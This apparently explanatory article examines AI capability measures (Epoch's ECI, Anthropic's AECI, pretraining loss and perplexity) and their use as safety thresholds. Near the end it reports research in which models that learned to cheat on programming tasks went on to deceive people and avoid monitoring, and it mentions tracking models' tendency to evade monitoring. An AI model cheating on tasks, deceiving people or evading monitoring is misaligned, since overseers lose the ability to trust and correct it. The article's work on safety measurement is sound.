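An average of 65% does not mean that a model can do 65% of the job. Epoch's standard doesn't let strong results on one part of a task offset failure on another, since a good literature review doesn't make up for a failed experiment. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only 36% of the time. A model's average can therefore rise a great deal while the model still can't work unsupervised, and it can then gain that ability quite suddenly.

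The test covers only one small research organisation, and an employer with more routine work might get better results. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are ones that models still fail, so their average score understates how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

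Even so, the results are enough to reject the claim. They don't undermine the ECI as a ranking, because the two leaders in October were also first and second on the ECI. The mistake is to read a ranking as a standard of performance. Under the *Standards*, anyone who says a certain score is good enough for a job should show what people or models with that score can do, and no publisher has done this for an ECI of 174.

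### Anthropic's own version of the ECI

Single capability numbers also affect decisions about safety. Anthropic uses its Responsible Scaling Policy to decide which safeguards a model needs. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the company added the index to its evaluations for that policy to track progress over time. It did so with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

Anthropic's version, the AECI, uses Epoch's method but adds results from internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic published the results for Mythos Preview only as a plot in its system card (the safety report released with a model), so the analysis uses values read off the image.

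In December, Anthropic released some AECI values in a discussion of how to measure capability. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Sina Finance, lists several of them along with each model's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures its prediction error, so lower is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Epoch's ECI |
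|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

The AECI and Epoch's ECI are within about 2 points of each other for all four models. That is reassuring about the method, but these are older models from a competitor, so the agreement doesn't show how much Anthropic's internal benchmarks affect the scores of its own new models, and outsiders cannot check that effect.

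A difference of 2 points matters more when the scores are used to detect a change in the pace of progress. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart on Anthropic's AECI and 18 on the ECI, so progress between them was about a fifth faster as measured by the AECI. A company that responds to acceleration should therefore publish the underlying scores, or at least show whether the trend changes without the internal benchmarks.

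A general score can also be the wrong measure of danger. Suppose a company must add safeguards once a model reaches an ECI of 168. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in September, would be below the limit even though its Math-ECI was 170. Mathematics is not especially dangerous, but the same could happen with cybersecurity. Weak results in unrelated fields would lower a model's overall score without making it less able to break into a computer.

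### Limiting AI by its perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way to express pretraining loss:

loss = −(average of ln(probability the model gave to the text that actually came next))

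perplexity = exp(loss)

A model that always gave the correct continuation a probability of one-half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the proposal is for each company to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures in response.

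Loss has some advantages over a benchmark index. It doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmarks do, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It is also a single measurement, so there are no subscores to combine.

Loss measures only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward models for good results on tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) cites GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning.

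A limit based on loss alone could therefore stop the wrong model. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 (loss 0.876, ECI 138) and allowed o3 (loss about 0.90, ECI 147).

The two measures also differ on when progress was fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's ECI rose from 126 to 153. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The ECI frontier shows no comparable break in February. A regulator who relied only on loss would have seen little progress in 2024 and 2025 and a sudden surge in 2026, while one who used only the ECI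 would have seen steady progress throughout.

The loss figures depend on the text used to measure them. OpenAI used a fixed set from its own codebase, so the figures measure how well its models predict one company's code. Mowshowitz says OpenAI acknowledges the set is small. He also warns that losses are hard to compare between companies, because they tokenize text differently and train on different data.

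Kaplan's main objection to a limit is that companies that could not lower their loss any further would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit does not cover. This could make models less safe as well as harder to measure. The Sina Finance article cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and avoid monitoring.

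Kaplan would instead track several things, including a model's capability after all its training and its tendency to evade monitoring. These are a better basis for a limit than loss or the AECI alone, as long as they aren't averaged into a new overall score. A safety team needs to know whether a model is too good at even one dangerous thing, so a company could set a separate limit for each dangerous ability and treat a model as over the limit if it exceeded any of them. This reverses the minimum-score rule, which an employer would use to check that a model is good enough at everything a job requires.
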